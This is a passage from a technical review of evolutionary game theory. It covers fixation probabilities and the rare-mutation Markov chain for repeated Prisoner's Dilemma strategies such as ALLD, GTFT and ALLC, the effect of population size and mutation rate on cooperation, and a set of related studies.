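A later experiment by Grujić and Lenaerts tested the role of payoffs more directly. In it, 144 participants, also in groups of 16, played 50 rounds. Players in five groups saw their neighbours' payoffs and actions, while those in the other four saw only the actions. In a logistic regression, the effect of the payoff difference on switching was 0.064 per point when players saw payoffs and 0.026 when they did not. About 40% of the effect was therefore present when players could not see what their neighbours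 earned, so a Fermi curve fitted to switching alone may overstate how strongly people respond to others' success. Grujić and Lenaerts add that a large payoff gap might provoke an emotional reaction rather than deliberate imitation.

Other mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) found in simulations that, of the dynamics tested, only reinforcement learning, in which players adjust to their own past payoffs, reproduced all the experimental outcomes. The experiments used small groups, simultaneous decisions and at most 50 rounds. They provide evidence about how individuals switch strategies, but they cannot measure how the probability of takeover changes with population size.

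## Which strategy prevails when new mutants keep arriving?

A fixation probability is the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over the population. If new mutants keep arriving, no uniform population is permanent, because each mutant has some chance of replacing the residents. The long-run measure of a strategy's success is therefore the share of time the population spends with it. A strategy can have a large share because it takes over easily or because others rarely replace it.

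### The rare-mutation chain

Suppose mutants are so rare that each one is lost or fixed before the next appears. The population is then uniform almost all the time, and its history is a sequence of uniform populations. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that the shares of time in this limit come from a small Markov chain with one state per strategy. The chain moves from "everyone plays i" to "everyone plays j" with probability

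Λ(i→j) = μ(i→j) × ρ(i→j)

Here μ(i→j) is the relative frequency with which j mutants appear among i players, and ρ(i→j) is the probability that a single j mutant takes over.

The theorem applies under four conditions. Without mutation, lost strategies must stay lost, and every mixed population must eventually become uniform. Both conditions hold under the Fermi rule. Two mutants must also very rarely appear in the same step, and the small chain must have a unique stationary distribution, a set of shares that its moves leave unchanged.

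For the proof, Fudenberg and Imhof observed the full process only when the population is uniform. If ε is the overall mutation rate, the probability of going from i to j between two such observations approaches εΛ(i→j) as ε shrinks. Every move has the same factor ε, so ε affects how fast the chain moves but not each strategy's share of time. The population spends a share of time of order ε in mixtures of two strategies, and even less in mixtures of three or more.

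The small chain makes calculations much easier because it has only eight states, whereas a population of 100 with eight available strategies has about 26 billion possible compositions.

With only two strategies and equal mutation rates, the shares have the same ratio as the two fixation probabilities:

(time with A) / (time with B) = ρ(B→A) / ρ(A→B)

In a large population, the strategy with the lower barrier therefore prevails, even if both kinds of takeover are extremely rare.

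Unequal mutation rates can change the outcome in small populations. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies, each the best reply to itself, under the Moran process. With equal mutation rates, the shares are 72%, 6% and 22% at N = 10. If players of the second strategy mutate a hundred times less often than the others, its share rises to 87%. At N = 50, the same change raises its share only to 0.4%, because the fixation probabilities then differ by much more than a factor of a hundred.

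### Why one exponentially unlikely step matters so much

For three strategies X, Y and Z with equal mutation rates, the share of time with X is proportional to

w(X) = ρ(Y→X)ρ(Z→X) + ρ(Y→Z)ρ(Z→X) + ρ(Z→Y)ρ(Y→X)

Each product contains one step out of Y and one step out of Z, and these steps lead to X from either starting point. With K strategies, each product has K − 1 steps, one out of every strategy except X.

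A step is "easy" if its probability stays constant or falls as a power of N, and "hard" if it falls exponentially with N. Suppose easy steps lead to X from every other strategy, directly or through intermediate strategies, but every step out of X is hard. Then w(X) contains a product of easy-step probabilities, which falls no faster than a power of N. For any other strategy, every product includes the probability of a step out of X and therefore falls exponentially. Exponential decay eventually outpaces any power of N, so X's share tends to 1 as N grows.

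A detour through several neutral strategies reduces w(X) by only a factor of N per neutral step. If every product contains a hard step, the strategy with the smallest sum of barrier heights along a product prevails in large populations.

### Adding ALLC to ALLD and GTFT

Tkadlec and colleagues applied this reasoning to the repeated donation game. If mutants can play only ALLD or GTFT, and GTFT's level of forgiveness q is below q\* = (1 − κ)/(1 + κ), where κ is the cost, then GTFT has the lower barrier and its share of time tends to 1. If mutants can also play ALLC, ALLD's share tends to 1 instead, for any κ and any q strictly between 0 and 1.

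For κ = 0.5, q = 0.1 and β = 10, the six fixation probabilities are:

| Residents → mutant | Dependence on N | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD → GTFT | exponential | 0.0038 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| ALLD → ALLC | exponential | 5 × 10⁻²²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ |
| GTFT → ALLD | exponential | 6 × 10⁻⁷⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁷² |
| GTFT → ALLC | 1/N | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| ALLC → GTFT | 1/N | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| ALLC → ALLD | constant | 0.99 | 0.99 |

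Both steps out of ALLD are unlikely. A defector has almost no chance of taking over a GTFT population directly. But ALLC is neutral among GTFT players and can replace them by chance, after which almost any defector takes over.

At N = 100, an average of 266 GTFT mutants appear before one replaces ALLD, and about 100 ALLC mutants appear before one replaces GTFT. A single ALLD mutant is usually enough to replace ALLC. The population spends time at ALLD, GTFT and ALLC in roughly these proportions.

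| N | ALLD | GTFT | ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.003 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Without ALLC, the share of ALLD at N = 100 would be only about 10⁻⁷⁴. ALLC changes the long-run outcome even though the population plays it only 0.3% of the time. Tkadlec and colleagues confirmed its role by simulating the same system with a second copy of ALLD in place of ALLC, and cooperation stayed high at all sufficiently low mutation rates.

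The ratio of GTFT's share to ALLD's is close to (N + 1) × ρ(ALLD→GTFT). Whether GTFT prevails over ALLD therefore depends almost entirely on whether its fixation probability among defectors exceeds the neutral benchmark. In this example, GTFT has the larger share in populations of up to about 55.

At N = 100, the result also depends on how often each strategy mutates. If defectors mutated three times as often as the others, GTFT's share would rise from 27% to 53%. At N = 1,000, the same change would make no visible difference.

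The theorem describes the very long run. In a population of 1,000, on average about 1,000 ALLC mutants must arrive before one takes over from GTFT, but about 6 × 10¹³ GTFT mutants must arrive before one takes over from ALLD. A population that starts with GTFT therefore loses cooperation fairly soon and, in practice, never regains it.

### Why an earlier model found that TFT can prevail

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied a similar system with TFT in place of GTFT. The population cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. Although ALLD was the only strict Nash equilibrium (the only strategy that was the unique best reply to itself), the population could spend almost all its time playing TFT.

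*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) points out that TFT also has a complexity cost in that model. Without defectors, ALLC is therefore slightly better than TFT rather than neutral.

The time the population spends with TFT relative to ALLD is approximately ρ(ALLD→TFT)/ρ(TFT→ALLC). In a donation game of m rounds, TFT loses κ to ALLD only in the first round and has a fixed complexity cost per game, so both losses per round shrink as m grows. Which strategy prevails then depends on whether the game becomes long or the population becomes large first.

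- **Long games first.** With enough rounds, both losses are negligible for a given N. TFT takes over from ALLD with a probability of order 1/√N, because it gains only among its own kind, and ALLC takes over from TFT with a probability of about 1/N. The ratio grows like √N, so TFT's share tends to 1.
- **Large populations first.** With a fixed number of rounds, TFT's small loss against ALLD adds up to a barrier, and its takeover probability falls exponentially. ALLC's small advantage over TFT gives it a constant probability of takeover. ALLD's share tends to 1.

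The next table shows TFT's share of time under the Fermi rule, with κ = 0.5, a complexity cost of 0.1 per game and β = 10 for payoffs per round.

| N | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

In every column, TFT's share eventually falls as the population grows. It approaches 1 only if the number of rounds grows as well.

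This explains why the 2005 and 2023 results do not conflict. GTFT forgives a fixed share q of defections, so it loses qκ per round to ALLD however long the game is. Tkadlec and colleagues keep q fixed while N grows, which creates a barrier. If q shrank at least as fast as 1/√N, the total barrier βNH would stay bounded, and GTFT could prevail. At N = 1,000, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises GTFT's share from practically zero to 96%. With q = 0.01, ALLD overtakes GTFT only near N = 19,000.

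Mistakes in play make TFT easier to replace. For a population of 100 in which players sometimes make errors, *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives TFT a fixation probability of 0.013 among defectors, slightly above the neutral value of 0.01. ALLC then easily invades TFT because it avoids the long runs of retaliation that follow a mistake between two TFT players.

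### Indirect invasion

The replacement of GTFT by ALLC and then by ALLD is an example of an indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant spreads by chance and creates conditions that favor another mutant. A strategy can be well protected against every direct invasion and still be vulnerable to an indirect one. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a proof that no strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is robust against indirect invasions if every possible strategy is allowed.

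Defectors are also vulnerable to indirect invasion. Suppose a strategy cooperates with probability 0.8 after the co-player cooperates and never after the co-player defects. In a very long game, it never cooperates with ALLD or with its own kind, so it is neutral among defectors. But a GTFT player can start cooperation with it by forgiving a defection. With κ = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the payoff formula that Tkadlec and colleagues use gives a GTFT mutant 0.107 per round in a population of these players, who earn nothing from each other. GTFT earns more than they do whatever its share of the population, and it takes over a large population with probability 0.66 at β = 10.

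Adding this fourth strategy creates a path from ALLD to GTFT without a hard step. As the population grows, the shares then approach about 71% for ALLD and 29% for GTFT, instead of 100% for ALLD. The three-strategy theorem holds for the strategies it includes, but does not show that defection always prevails in large populations when mutations are rare.

Complexity costs can close such paths. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) studies repeated games in which more complex strategies have small costs. ALLD is then evolutionarily stable, because a more complex strategy that behaves the same way among defectors earns slightly less. But as the costs shrink, almost neutral mutants again drive the dynamics. How small the cost must be depends on N, because a fixed cost of δ per round makes the neutral step hard once N is much larger than 1/(βδ).

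### Separate populations for separate roles

In some games the players have different roles, such as sender and receiver of a signal. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2018) extends the rare-mutation chain to these games by giving each role its own population. A state of the chain specifies one strategy for each role.

A mutant interacts only with members of the other populations, which stay uniform until the mutant is lost or fixed. Its payoff advantage over the residents of its own population therefore does not change as it spreads, so the earlier closed form for the fixation probability under a constant payoff difference applies, with no correction for self-interaction.

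Coordination is harder to change when each role has its own population. In a single population, the mutants' initial disadvantage d − b shrinks as they meet more of their own kind, so the barrier height is less than half of d − b. In separate populations, mutants in the first role to change keep the full disadvantage until they have taken over, so the exponent is βN(d − b). Mutants in the other role then have an advantage and can take over easily.

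Neutral steps are common in games with several stages, because strategies that differ only in situations that never arise earn the same payoff. Veller and Hayward note that such games typically have no strict Nash equilibrium, so an analysis based on evolutionary stability often gives no answer, while the rare-mutation chain still gives one. In a signalling game with several equilibria, they found that the most informative one prevailed. In another signalling game, the population also spent a significant share of its time in states that were not equilibria, especially when it was small.

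### How rare must mutations be?

The chain is exact only as the mutation rate approaches zero. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2012), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, compared its stationary distribution with that of the full process. They found that, for every game except coexistence games, the chain is a good approximation when the mutation rate is below about 1/(N ln N). This threshold is about 0.002 for a population of 100 and 0.00014 for a population of 1,000.

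The condition reflects how long a mutant takes, on average, to be lost or fixed. Even for a neutral mutant, this time grows only as N ln N steps, because most neutral mutants disappear quickly. If the next mutant usually arrives later than that, the population is usually uniform when it does.

For coexistence games, mutation must be exponentially rare because mixed populations last so long. Wu and colleagues give a bound of order exp(−N)/√N. In the earlier coexistence example with a = 1, b = 3, c = 2, d = 1 and β = 1, takeover in a population of 100 took 2.6 billion steps on average. Even at one mutation per billion steps, a new mutant would often appear before the mixture ended. The exact exponent depends on the payoffs and β, but no realistic mutation rate is low enough if the population is large and selection is not weak.

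Neutral steps can also cause problems when a third strategy is available. A neutral mutant that takes over a population of 100 needs about 19,600 steps to do so, far longer than the average mutant lasts. With a mutation probability of 0.002 per step, about 40 more mutants appear while ALLC replaces GTFT. In the example above, a defector earns more than both cooperative strategies once about 44% of the population plays ALLC, so ALLD can begin to spread before ALLC has taken over. Some steps of the chain may therefore be inaccurate even if the population is uniform most of the time.

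Tkadlec and colleagues cite behavioural experiments to argue that people experiment far more often than the approximation allows. In the experiment with 400 students described earlier, players also often switched to an action that none of their neighbours had used. This is good evidence that pure imitation does not adequately describe behaviour in such experiments, but weaker evidence about the mutation rate in these models, because changing from cooperation to defection in one round is not the same as adopting a new strategy for a repeated game. Players may also experiment more in a short, unfamiliar laboratory game than they do elsewhere.

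### Frequent mutation can favour cooperation

When Tkadlec and colleagues simulated more frequent mutation, cooperation could be high even with κ above 0.5, where rare mutations produced very little of it. Players could use any reactive strategy, which sets one probability of cooperating after the co-player cooperates and another after the co-player defects. With N = 100 and β = 10, cooperation was highest at mutation rates of 0.01 to 0.03. For strategies that also respond to the player's own last move, it was highest at rates of 0.03 to 0.05.

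When mutation makes players choose strategies entirely at random, they cooperate half the time. As the mutation rate falls, cooperation drops almost to zero, then rises steeply to nearly one at a rate of around 0.1. It falls again as the rate approaches about 0.0001.

A system with only ALLD, GTFT and ALLC shows the same pattern. With N = 100, κ = 0.7, q = 0.1 and β = 10, the rare-mutation chain predicts that the population plays ALLD more than 99.9% of the time. The simulations match this prediction at mutation rates of 0.004 or less, but at rates between about 0.025 and 0.063, most players use GTFT and the cooperation rate is about 0.9.

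Tkadlec and colleagues explain the difference by two effects. In a population of defectors, repeated mutation introduces several GTFT players at once, so they do not all have to descend from a single mutant. They are more likely to reach the number at which they earn more than defectors, which is about a quarter of the population when κ = 0.7.

In a population of GTFT players, repeated mutation keeps a few defectors present. ALLC is then no longer neutral, because it loses more to defectors than GTFT does. With κ = 0.5 and q = 0.1, a constant 1% of defectors gives ALLC a payoff disadvantage of 0.0045. At N = 100 and β = 10, a difference of this size lowers a single mutant's fixation probability from 0.01 to about 0.0005. A few defectors therefore help prevent ALLC from replacing GTFT by neutral drift, which would leave the population vulnerable to defectors.

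Non-heritable variation also increased cooperation, though generally by less. In these simulations, individuals sometimes played a random strategy without passing it on to those who copied them.

These results come from simulations in which all individuals can revise their strategies in the same time step, whereas the exact formula for the fixation probability assumes one revision at a time. Tkadlec and colleagues report similar results either way. They also found the pattern in populations of 100 and 200, but the best mutation rate depends on κ and N. The simulations do not show how that rate changes in much larger populations, so they do not give a scaling law for frequent mutation comparable to the exponential law.

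The reason mutation favours cooperation differs between models. *When and how does mutation-generated variation promote the evolution of cooperation?* (2019) studied a finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in infinite populations. Interactions with new mutants usually benefited unconditional defectors most, but interactions with the mutants' descendants could still increase cooperation at intermediate mutation rates. The strategies behind this increase exploited others' willingness to cooperate rather than encouraging reciprocity.

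The timing of mutations can also matter. *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation* (Pal, Lambert and Nowak, 2025) starts with a population of ALLC players and introduces one defector. Once the number of defectors passes a threshold, some offspring of ALLC players adopt a different strategy, which may stop the defectors and allow ALLC to recover. In the infinite-population version of the model, there is an optimal mutation rate at which ALLC is most frequent. Because defectors trigger these mutations, the result does not apply to mutants that arrive at random.

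### How recent studies use the chain

Researchers still use the rare-mutation chain widely, but they do not always check how their conclusions depend on population size. García and Traulsen check this by comparing cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for three sets of strategies over a range of population sizes. Using only ALLC, TFT and ALLD overestimates cooperation relative to using sets that include all strategies responding to the co-player's last move. One of their simulations uses N = 20 and a mutation probability of 0.001, well below 1/(N ln N) ≈ 0.017.

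In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) apply the chain to firms that choose between two technologies and can commit in advance to choosing different ones. They find that rewards lead to more coordination than punishments. Their comparisons of incentive budgets all use N = 100 and β = 0.1. They also state that the approximation remains valid beyond the strict limit of rare mutations.

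This is plausible for the population they study but not for a much larger one. In their second game, firms that make no commitment face a coexistence pair with a = 0.5, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 0, where A is the high-profit technology. The lifetime of the mixture grows like exp(0.05βN). With β = 0.1, the exponent is 0.5 at N = 100, so mixtures end quickly. At N = 10,000 it is 50, and the chain would no longer describe the population at any realistic mutation rate.

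*Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* uses the chain for a game in which players can announce an intention to cooperate before they act. Its well-mixed analysis varies the intensity of selection and a cost of reasoning, but not population size. The result again depends on which strategies are included. With four strategies, defectors that falsely announce cooperation dominate, but with all eight, staying silent and defecting is most common.

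Population size could matter here because the reasoning cost lowers the payoff of false announcers but not of silent defectors. Without this cost, the two kinds of defector are neutral towards each other, and a single false announcer takes over a population of silent defectors with probability 1/N. With a cost of 0.2 and β = 1, this probability instead falls like exp(−0.2N). Testing for such changes takes little computation, since a chain with eight strategies requires only 56 fixation probabilities for each population size.
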